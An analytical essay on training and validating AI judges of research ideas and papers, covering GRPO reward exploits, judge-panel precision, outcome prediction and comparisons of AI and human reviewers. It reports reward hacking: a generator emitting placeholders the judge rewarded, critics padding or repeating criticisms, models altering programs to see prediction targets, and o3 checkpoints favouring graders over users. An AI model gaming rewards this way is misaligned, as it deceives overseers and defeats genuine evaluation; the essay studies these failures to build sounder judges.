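GRPO can spread an exploit this quickly because it compares answers within a group. Suppose one of eight answers is a placeholder and earns the group's only reward. The mean reward is 0.125, so the placeholder has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the seven real attempts has −0.125. Genuine matches were rare at this stage, so real attempts seldom earned rewards that would have reduced the placeholder's advantage. Once all eight answers are placeholders, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so nothing pushes the generator back towards real ideas.

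The generator may have copied its first placeholders from its prompt. The published prompt shows the required format with a description in square brackets where the idea belongs. If the generator occasionally copied this template, its output would have been very close to the exploit.

The published training settings include no KL penalty, but an ordinary one might not have prevented the exploit. If the original model wrote a placeholder once in 1,000 answers, a model that always wrote one would diverge from it by ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. With a coefficient of 0.03, the value used to train Scientific Judge, the penalty would be about 0.2, while the reward would rise by almost 1.

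Salimi and colleagues found the exploit by reading samples that had received a reward of 1. They fixed it by changing the judge, whose published instructions now prohibit making up an idea if the text is only a placeholder. This blocks the known exploit, but the judge still sees the abstract while it interprets the idea. It might be safer to have one model list the idea's components without seeing the abstract, so that a placeholder would produce an empty list, and then have a second model compare the list with the abstract.

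The problem also occurs outside research ideas. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that collapsed into producing empty opening phrases, which a judge rewarded even though it had been given the correct answers. The paper also found that majority voting was not a reliable defence.

In other, milder exploits in the Salimi experiments, the generator wrote ideas that were very long, vague, or full of specific but irrelevant detail. A long idea that lists ten methods has ten chances to include the right one. A vague idea, such as training on "the most useful data", can seem to match many different abstracts.

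To counter the bias towards length, the team's version of GRPO gives each token less weight in longer ideas. A token in a 300-token idea gets a third of the weight of one in a 100-token idea, so the two ideas have the same total influence on training. This doesn't stop the judge from preferring long ideas. It could even help the generator learn an exploit as short as the placeholder more quickly, because each of its few tokens would get a large weight.

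### Two analysts and an evaluator

The team tried more than 50 prompts and several kinds of judge, including keyword matching and a checklist of required elements, before settling on a panel of two analysts and an evaluator. The analysts have identical instructions. Each breaks the abstract into its main methodological elements and checks which appear in the idea. They read and answer each other's comments, usually over two rounds. The evaluator then reads the discussion and gives the idea a score of 1 or 0. The same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, plays all three roles.

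To compare judges, seven experts labelled 177 generated ideas as matches or non-matches by majority vote. The ideas came from several training runs and included known exploits. Precision is the share of a judge's awards that went to true matches, and recall is the share of true matches that received an award. The team report these averages over five runs:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
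| Single call | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| One analyst | 0.906 | – |
| Three analysts and an evaluator | 0.962 | 0.372 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator (final version) | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Moderator, analyst and critic, with no evaluator | 1.00 | 0.033 |

Salimi and colleagues prioritized precision because the generator learns to exploit the judge if it is rewarded for ideas that don't match the abstract. Missed matches also do some harm, because if two ideas in a group match and the judge identifies only one, training discourages the other.

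A judge can also reach high precision by rarely giving an award, as the last row shows. The final panel gives far fewer awards than the single call, so some of its advantage may come from caution rather than debate. A fairer comparison would make the single call equally cautious, for example by awarding 1 only when several separate calls all agree.

In the team's published example of a debate, the idea captures a paper's central method but leaves out its theory and its main application. The first analyst leans towards 0 (no match), then switches to 1 (match) after reading the second analyst's argument that these omissions are secondary. The evaluator agrees. The switch seems reasonable here, but a bad argument may also persuade an analyst. Neither analyst is assigned to argue against a match, because the final version has no critic. The evaluator also has lenient instructions to accept an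 idea when some main parts match and others differ, so an idea that lists many methods could pass.

One model plays every role, so the analysts and the evaluator probably share many blind spots. A model that fills in a placeholder when it judges alone may well do so as an analyst too. The explicit instruction not to fill in placeholders may therefore have mattered more than the debate.

### Zero errors in 17 awards

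The team say the final panel eliminated false awards on the expert-labelled examples, but it gave only about 17 awards per run. Its accuracy was 0.78, so it got about 39 of the 177 ideas wrong. With no false awards, all 39 were missed matches. Its recall was 0.30, so those 39 made up 70% of the true matches, which means there were about 56 true matches and the panel found about 17 of them.

If a fraction *f* of a judge's awards are false in the long run, the chance of seeing none in 17 is

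$$(1 - f)^{17}.$$

This falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.16, so finding no false awards in 17 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 16% of awards being false. The same calculation for the 121 non-matches gives an upper limit of 2.4% wrongly rewarded. Running the judge five times on the same ideas shows that it is consistent, but doesn't test it on new ideas.

A judge with a true precision of 0.906, the figure for a single analyst, would get 17 awards out of 17 right about 19% of the time. The team also used the same 177 ideas to choose among dozens of prompts and panels, which favours judges that scored well partly by luck. Panels with two, four and six analysts all had perfect precision while the panel with three did not, which also suggests that chance played a part.

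Precision could be much lower in training because true matches are rarer there. Nearly a third of the test ideas were matches. Suppose only 5% of the generator's ideas are matches, and the judge rewards 30% of them and 2.4% of the rest. Out of 1,000 ideas, it would reward 15 matches and about 23 non-matches. Precision may be far better than this because 2.4% is an upper limit, but the test can't rule out precision this low.

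Even a much larger test set couldn't prove that the judge was reliable, because the test ideas are fixed while training keeps changing what the generator writes. Suppose an exploit appears in one idea out of 1,000. A random sample of 177 ideas would miss it 84% of the time. In training, 320 questions with eight ideas each over 15 epochs produce 38,400 ideas, so the exploit would turn up about 38 times even if its frequency stayed the same. But each reward makes it more common. The placeholder's share of rewards rose from almost none to nearly all in about five epochs.

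A model's tendency to please its judge may also grow during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI on checkpoints of the o3 model from before safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with what they believed the grader rewarded, even against users or developers.

Experts would therefore need to label fresh samples throughout training, especially those with high rewards. Salimi and colleagues published the reward curve for the run with the placeholder, but no curve for the final panel and no expert check of the ideas it rewarded.

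### What experts thought of the ideas

The trained generator does produce real ideas, and experts rated some aspects of them highly. In the test that included LDC, on open questions from PhD candidates, their average scores out of 5 were:

| Generator | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Fine-tuned on accepted papers | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
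| Trained with the judge, best of 10 | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

The final system scored highest for novelty and effectiveness among the seven that the experts rated, and third for feasibility. If the standard error is about 0.26, as in the LDC study, the gain of 0.60 in novelty is unlikely to be due to chance, while the gain of 0.45 in effectiveness is less certain. These questions had no accepted abstract to match, so the system seems to have learned something in training that carries over to new problems.

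It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from training, though. For each question, the final system wrote ten ideas, and the same model picked the one it rated most novel. The team did this to match the compute used by rival systems, which call a model many times per idea. But the original and fine-tuned models were tested without this selection, and the experts didn't rate single ideas from the trained generator. Picking the most novel of ten could explain much of the improvement in novelty, particularly as the training reward favours predictable ideas. Applying the same selection to the original model would show how much of the improvement it explains.

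Fine-tuning on only 80 accepted papers also achieved nearly half of the novelty gain without any judge, although feasibility fell.

### Exploits in the training of critics

Critics trained by reinforcement learning to write better criticism can exploit their reward too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain why. They found that 20–30% of existing models' correct choices came with flawed criticism. Because a critic choosing between two answers can often guess right, the researchers added a reward for making the same criticisms as a human.

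They first measured this by recall, here the share of the human's criticisms that the critic also made. The critic learned to write far too many. Its reward rose, but it did worse on benchmarks. Suppose a human made three criticisms:

| Critic's behaviour | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 3 criticisms, 2 of which match | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Makes 20 criticisms, 3 of which match | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

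Recall favours the second critic, while F1, which combines recall with precision, favours the first. Wang and colleagues switched to F1, but late in longer training runs the critic began to repeat its criticisms. Its responses became extremely long, and its similarity reward rose while its choices became less accurate. The repeats probably counted as extra matches. The team then told the model that measures similarity to check for repetition first.

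Their data came from general chat, not peer review, but a critic rewarded for covering the points in conference reviews would have the same incentive. The incentive might be stronger, because a paper with four reviews offers many more points to cover.

Human criticisms are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained another reward model to predict the similarity reward where no human had written any. Its accuracy fell as the critic's writing changed if they left it fixed, but stayed high if they kept updating it on the critic's latest output. The updates needed no new human work because they compared the new output with human criticisms they already had. Updating the judge in the Salimi experiments would take more human work, since experts would have to decide whether each new idea matches its abstract.

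## Whether scores given to ideas predict results

Experts liked some of the ideas in the Salimi experiments, but nobody carried them out, so the effectiveness scores were forecasts. Two linked studies from Stanford University tested such forecasts. In the first, experts scored written research ideas. In the second, researchers carried out some of those ideas and other experts scored the finished projects.

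### Ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from language processing researchers with ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest language models. All the ideas were new ways to prompt a language model, to get safer answers or better code, for example, because one person can test such an idea within a few months.

Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea and received $300. Claude wrote 4,000 short ideas for each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. Claude then compared its ideas in pairs to find the best. For a third set, Si picked the best of Claude's ideas by hand. A language model rewrote everything in one style, after which experts in a small test could tell the two sources apart only half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine researchers, 24 of whom had also written ideas,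 then wrote 298 blind reviews with scores from 1 to 10:

| Average score | Experts' ideas | Claude's ideas, ranked by Claude | Claude's ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviewers rated Claude's ideas significantly more novel, whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were never significant. Only the hand-picked set scored significantly higher overall, and only in two of the three analyses.

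The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea just for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compared fairly typical expert ideas with the best ones that Claude or Si could find among hundreds.

### How far the judges agreed

To measure agreement, the team split each idea's reviewers in half. They used one half to find the top and bottom quarter of the ideas and checked how often the other half agreed. The other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 papers about language models.

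The spread of the overall scores allows a rough estimate of their reliability. Single scores had a variance of about 3.2. If reviewers' scores for the same idea were unrelated, averaging the 2.3 reviews that a typical idea received would reduce the variance to 1.4. The actual variance of the averages was only slightly higher, at 1.6, so one reviewer's score has a reliability of only about 0.08, compared with 0.327 for ICLR papers. Even a critic that perfectly predicted what reviewers' scores have in common would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with these averages.

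Language models did no better as judges. Si and colleagues tested five set-ups on the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The best, in which Claude compared ideas in pairs, was right 53.3% of the time. The worst, the AI Scientist's reviewer, was right 43.3% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a test of 60 ideas, which would give a standard error of about 6.5 points, so none of the five was clearly better or worse than guessing.

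The result for Claude matters most here because the team had already tested it against peer review. They rewrote ICLR submissions as project proposals and asked Claude which of two had been accepted. It got 71.4% right, so they trusted it to rank its own ideas. On new ideas, Claude showed almost none of this skill. Noisier labels explain part of the drop, and the rewritten proposals may have kept hints of how the projects turned out. A developer who validates a critic on conference decisions could easily make the same mistake of trusting it to judge new ideas.

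Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.10). A critic trained on the overall scores would therefore learn almost nothing about whether an idea is feasible.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen received an expert's idea and 24 received one of Claude's, without knowing the source. The researchers had three months to carry out the idea and spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and each delivered the code and a four-page paper. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five per project.

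| Average score | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Claude's ideas, before | Claude's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the work began, Claude's ideas scored significantly higher than the experts' ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with so few projects, none of these later differences was significant. (Most were significant when the team counted every review separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.) There is much stronger evidence that scores fell more for Claude's ideas than for the experts', since that difference was significant on every measure (p = 0.025 for novelty and 0.004 or less for the rest).

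Luck probably accounts for part of why the scores of Claude's ideas fell further than those of the experts' ideas. In the first study, the 24 Claude ideas had scored about half a point above Claude's average for expected effectiveness, and the 19 expert ideas about a quarter of a point below the experts' average. With reviews this noisy, most of such a lead would disappear when the ideas were reviewed again. Luck could therefore explain up to 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which Claude's ideas fell further in effectiveness, leaving at least one point unexplained.

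Reviewers' comments suggest why. Reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that their score depended on it. Those who saw the finished project knew whether it had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and badly chosen measures, which few reviewers of the idea alone had mentioned.

Within each group, the overall scores before and after were almost uncorrelated, at −0.09 for Claude's ideas and 0.16 for the experts'. The 95% intervals are roughly −0.5 to 0.3 and −0.3 to 0.6, so the samples are too small to rule out a moderate correlation. Noise in the first set of reviews would also hide much of any real relationship.

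### A critic in perfect agreement

Random disagreement mostly averages out over 24 ideas, so reviewers seem to have overrated something that Claude's ideas had in common. This is the shared bias *b* described earlier, and a critic trained on such reviews would learn it.

A critic that exactly reproduced the average review of every idea would agree perfectly with the expert reviewers. But it would rate Claude's ideas 1.2 points more effective than the experts' own ideas, when the finished projects based on Claude's ideas turned out 0.7 points less effective. A developer who used this critic to filter a mixed pool would keep mostly Claude's ideas, and a generator trained on its scores would learn to write more like Claude.

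Because the reviewers assume success, their scores also ignore an idea's chance of failing. In an invented example, one idea for training image classifiers would earn a paper an 8 if it worked, but has a one in ten chance of working. A plainer idea would earn a 6 and has a four in five chance. If a failed project earns a 3, the expected scores are 3.5 and 5.4. A reviewer who assumes success gives 8 and 6, so the critic learns to prefer the first idea, although its expected score is lower. By contrast, the conference reviewers whose comments Spark's team rewrote knew how the experiments had turned out.

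Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so these scores are a poor guide to the ideas that current models write. But the problem for critics isn't specific to that model, because any generator's ideas may share traits that impress people who can't yet see results.

### Predicting which idea will win

A critic can instead learn from results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. For instance, it might compare two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety rules and predict which succeeds more often.

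A language model extracted the ideas and results from conference papers. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper's experiments, so that differences in set-up wouldn't decide the outcome. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that did better on most of them was the winner. This gave 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. People checked the test pairs in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% by the last round. A search program also gave the model summaries of earlier papers.

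The trained system got 77.0% of the test pairs right, counting an answer only if it stayed the same when the order of the two ideas was swapped. Without the training, GPT-4.1 got about 52%. Training it to write out its reasoning first gave 48%, perhaps because the examples of reasoning came from a model whose accuracy was close to chance.

The team also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs in language processing, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs and the system on 64.4%. The difference is seven pairs, or about 1.5 standard errors, so the result is stronger evidence that experts find the task hard than that the system beats them. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the experts' accuracy to 60.0%.

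To guard against leaked results, Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in each test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff of June 2024, excluded later papers from the system's searches, and left all results out of the descriptions. They then tested whether the system relied on superficial cues. It was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it. It slightly preferred longer descriptions. The team also used a language model to suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as favouring specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% where it didn't. The system relies on such cues to some extent, but they can't explain most of its accuracy.

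It is harder to rule out that the system does well by recognizing which idea is the paper's own, since researchers rarely publish a method that loses to its competitors. The test for recency covers part of this, but the best check uses ideas that nobody selected for success. The team had 33 such cases from the Stanford project, each pairing an unpublished idea with an existing method. The system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many of the new ideas beat the existing method, so always picking the new idea, or always picking the existing method, might have worked as well.

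### Judges trained on results in 2026

Later studies used larger sets of results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to predict which idea in a pair performed better. It was right 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. But the training and test pairs came from the same language-processing leaderboards. On newer leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the trained Qwen models scored 41–49%, below the 50% that consistent guessing would give.

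Correct labels didn't ensure genuine reasoning. When Mule and colleagues rewarded one version of the model for right answers, it stopped producing reasons. After they added a penalty for short responses, it repeated the same few sentences before answering. Another version gave as a reason for its choices that an idea was "more recent", though neither description had a date.

Other teams run programs themselves and train on the output. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on 497,056 programs and what each printed when it ran. On new programs for the same 17 tasks as the training programs, it predicted the validation score to within 5% in 78.1% of cases. A rule based on each task's usual result was that close in 55.2% of cases, so much of the model's accuracy requires no judgement of the program. The team used the model to choose among candidate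 programs, and ran the chosen one when the model was unsure.

Showing a model past results can improve its predictions without any training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 ranked proposed changes to AI systems by their expected benefit. The rank correlation between its predictions and the real benefits rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when its prompt included records of earlier experiments on the same system. Records from other systems helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test. One reason is that the same change can help one system and harm another. For example, a variant of a training method called Muon usually improved results on other systems but worsened them on a system that already used Muon.

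Current models can predict results fairly well even without such records. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models write 288 ideas for eight tasks and tested them. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual changes. It saw the code as well as the idea, and the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to worsen the score, which probably made the direction easier to guess.

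Picking the best of many is harder than choosing between two. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, found that DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better of two programs 61.5% of the time. When it had to rank a larger set, its ranking correlated with the real one at only about 0.23.

### A generator rewarded by real experiments

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a system that turned each idea into code, ran it and used the result as the reward, without a critic. One task was to improve the training of a small language model within 25 minutes, and another was to improve a method for teaching a model mathematics.

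A search that fed good results back into the prompt raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from a graduate class. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward but not the best reward in each round. By the end, 119 of 128 ideas for the language-model task proposed one of two simple changes, up from 51 at the start.

The reward explains much of this. It was 1 divided by the model's final loss, or 0 if the code failed. An idea that ran but only matched the starting point earned about 0.307, and the best idea from the search would have earned 0.318. The generator could therefore gain far more by proposing ideas that ran than by proposing ideas that lowered the loss. Its average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, which is roughly what would happen if the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80% and the ideas got no better.

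Running real experiments doesn't prevent cheating either. During development, models repeatedly changed the program so that it had access to the words it was meant to predict, and the team had to lock down the evaluation.

### What the labels cost and what they miss

In the second Stanford study, each researcher earned $20 an hour plus $600, or about $2,660 for an average project. Reviews added about $210. Automated runs are much cheaper. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, one 25-minute run on the eight GPUs of the language-model task costs about $8. The experiments that Wang and colleagues collected average 65 GPU-hours each, or about $160. Conference reviews and citation counts are free to developers, but citation counts reward popularity.

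| Source of labels | Approximate cost | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference reviews | Free | Tens of thousands of finished papers | How an untested idea would turn out |
| Reviews of ideas | $25 per review | Any idea that someone can write down | Results |
| Published results | Extraction and checking | Methods with benchmark scores | Most failures |
| Automated runs | $8 to $160 in computing | Ideas that an agent can code and test quickly | Slow, costly or hard-to-measure work |
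| Projects by hired researchers | $2,900 including reviews | Ideas that one person can test in three months | Long-term potential |

Benchmark results also don't measure whether a theory explains something or whether a question was worth asking. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 experts the same research problems, with another AI to write the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best expert attempts in less than half the computing time. But the problems were ready-made, ran on one GPU and came with a quick, reliable score. In 540 solutions from 18 models, the researchers found no component that wasn't already in the literature. A critic trained on results like these would have no examples of a truly new idea succeeding.

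Results are noisy too, but less so than reviews of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each. They estimate that even someone who knew an experiment's true average score would mispredict the score of a single run by about a fifth of the usual change from one experiment to the next.

### Whether a short project is a fair test

An ambitious idea may need years of work or a gifted team, and a hired researcher with 100 hours may make it look worse than it is. Some details of the second Stanford study support this objection. Six of Claude's ideas called for evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. A reviewer of one such project then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Those assigned Claude's ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for the other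 ideas. Nobody could revise the method after a first failure, as researchers normally would.

But Si and colleagues got the same result when they left out the six changed projects. Reviewers rated the projects' faithfulness to the original ideas at 6.4 for Claude's ideas and 6.5 for the experts', and gave the code identical average scores. The people working on Claude's ideas knew their topics slightly better. Because the ideas were assigned at random, poor execution could explain the larger fall only if Claude's ideas were harder to carry out well.

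The person or program implementing an idea affects the results more for some ideas than for others. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same results. The exceptions included open-ended ideas, where the two models in effect ran different experiments. Skill matters more when an idea is hard to get running. In the 2026 study by Si and colleagues, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for the mathematics task ran when Claude wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it.

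The objection therefore does little to weaken the Stanford result, which concerns prompting ideas meant to fit into three months. It is a much stronger objection to training a general critic of research on short projects. Such a critic would learn to favour ideas that produce results quickly, and if failed runs count as zero, it would also give lower scores to ideas that were merely hard to code. Treating failed runs as missing data and having someone else make a second attempt at promising ideas would remove some of that bias, but each label would cost more.

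## How AI reviewers compare with human experts in agreement and error detection

Carrying out every idea to see whether a critic was right would be too expensive, so most tests of AI reviewers compare them with human experts or check whether they find errors that researchers have planted. The studies from 2026 measured different things: how useful the comments are, how closely scores match human scores, how many errors a reviewer finds, and whether the same paper gets the same verdict twice. Their results can therefore seem to conflict. In one study AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts, and in another some models missed most of the planted flaws. An AI reviewer could make ten helpful suggestions about the invented paper A and score it close to the human average of 4.67, yet overlook a table that contradicts the text, and it might give the paper a 6 on a second run.

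Nearly all of these tests used prompted frontier models. Their results are a poor guide to how well a critic such as CycleReviewer performs, because trained critics usually start from older or smaller models. The weaknesses the tests found are more likely to carry over, because a trained critic keeps many of the blind spots of its underlying language model, and learning to reproduce human reviews doesn't reward it for finding errors that the reviewers missed.

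### Comments that help authors

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with human reviewers working under unusually good conditions. The 134 human reviews covered 124 paper drafts and came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to help academics improve drafts before submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. Claude reviewed each draft twice, once with only the human reviewers' guidelines and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

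*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and former editors of major journals both preferred Claude's reviews to those by human experts in the large majority of cases. GPT-5.5, which was the main judge, comes from a different company than Claude. It first listed the topics relevant to each draft, so that a paper without figures wouldn't lose or gain points for them, and then compared the two reviews. The editors compared a sample of the pairs without knowing who had written which review. Claude's reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

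GPT-5.5's judgments might simply reflect a bias towards the way language models write. To test this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The precaution was sensible because *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) found that many AI-based measures of review quality don't fully separate a review's substance from its writing. Given the editors' preference, a model's bias towards model-written text is unlikely to explain the whole result, although fluent writing can impress editors too.

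The study provides less evidence about critics than its title suggests. Under the rapidPeer guidelines, reviewers should not focus on whether a draft meets a particular journal's standard, so the comparison didn't test whether Claude could tell strong papers from weak ones. Reviewers should also be comprehensive, which favours a model that can easily comment on everything. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews improved the papers, or what would happen if many journals relied on the same models. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can help to improve papers but argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

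The largest trial of AI reviews so far took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that a system built on GPT-5 reviewed 22,977 papers in less than 24 hours, and that each paper also received at least two human reviews. The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs. According to Baumann and colleagues, respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. However, they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to focus on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

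About one in seven of the reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and more than half said it hadn't. Reviewers and chairs can therefore welcome an AI's comments even if these have little effect on their verdict. The verdict is the part of a review that a developer needs for filtering or best-of-n selection.

Studies of journal articles have reached opposite conclusions. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 BMJ Open articles in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal read reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who or what had written each review. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

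For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals point by point. One expert credited Claude with a catch that took careful reading. It noticed that the authors had reported numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible heart rate. Another expert objected that Gemini's comment on a method's accuracy overlooked the method's possible purpose, which may have been to come close to that accuracy with less computing.

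The project's page, *CMU Paper Reviewer*, reports that GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the top-rated human review on 48.6% of papers. For comparison, if a paper had three equally skilled human reviewers, a fourth of the same skill would beat all of them only a quarter of the time. However, the 48.6% counts ties as successes, which favors GPT-5.2 in this comparison.

### Why eight models are worth fewer than three people

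Single models now match human scores quite well, though how well depends on the model. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the reviewers' average than a human did, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse than the human. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, and Kimi K3 did best.

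A panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

To see why, suppose that each of *n* reviewers makes an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

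$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2 \, \frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and eight reviewers reduce the variance to an eighth. If ρ is 0.3, they reduce it only to (1 + 7 × 0.3) / 8, or 0.39. About 2.6 independent reviewers would do the same. In general, *n* reviewers are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones:

| Reviewers on the panel | Worth if ρ is 0.1 | Worth if ρ is 0.3 |
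|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

The variance never falls below ρσ², however many reviewers the panel has. If ρ is 0.3, a panel of any number of models can do no better than 3.3 independent reviewers.

By the same formula, eight models are worth 2.4 to 3.0 independent reviewers if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is between 0.24 and 0.33. Human reviewers' errors aren't fully independent either. If their correlation is 0.1, the correlation for the models has to be 0.31 to 0.40, three to four times as high. This is consistent with the study's estimate that the models' scoring errors are two to four times as correlated as the human ones.

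The problem is probably worse for trained critics that simulate a panel with a single model, as CycleReviewer does.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that when AI reviewers read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and attempts to discourage conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

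The study counts any departure from human judgement as an error, so some of the shared errors may not be mistakes. If all eight models identified a real flaw that the reviewers had missed and lowered their scores, the study would count the lower scores as errors. Its figures for comments are limited in a similar way. The eight reviews together left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, but the study did not credit the models for valid weaknesses that only they had raised.

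In some other comparisons, the AI and human reviewers read different versions of the paper. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) points out that studies based on accepted papers compare the AI's output with human reviews of an earlier manuscript. The AI therefore can't find weaknesses that the authors fixed before the accepted version.

### Whether conference decisions are a fair standard

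Human scores have a built-in advantage in predicting accept or reject decisions, because the area chair reads those scores before deciding. This makes the decisions a less neutral standard than they seem. If a chair accepted every paper whose average score was above some cut-off, the average would predict the decisions perfectly, even if the reviewers had chosen their scores at random.

This complicates the earlier finding by Baumann and colleagues that human scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions better than AI scores did. Human scores had less of a built-in advantage here than in most comparisons, because the AI scores came from reviews that ICLR's own reviewers had submitted and the chairs had also read. But the chairs may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, in which case the result partly reflects how much they trusted those reviews.

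An AI reviewer is at a greater disadvantage when the chair never saw its review. In one experiment by Wei and colleagues, nine AI decision-makers read the reviews of each submission and recommended a decision. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of the submissions after reading AI reviews and on 5.8% after reading the human reviews. This gap is not clear evidence against the AI reviews, because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews, and almost anyone who read them would be more likely to reach the same decisions.

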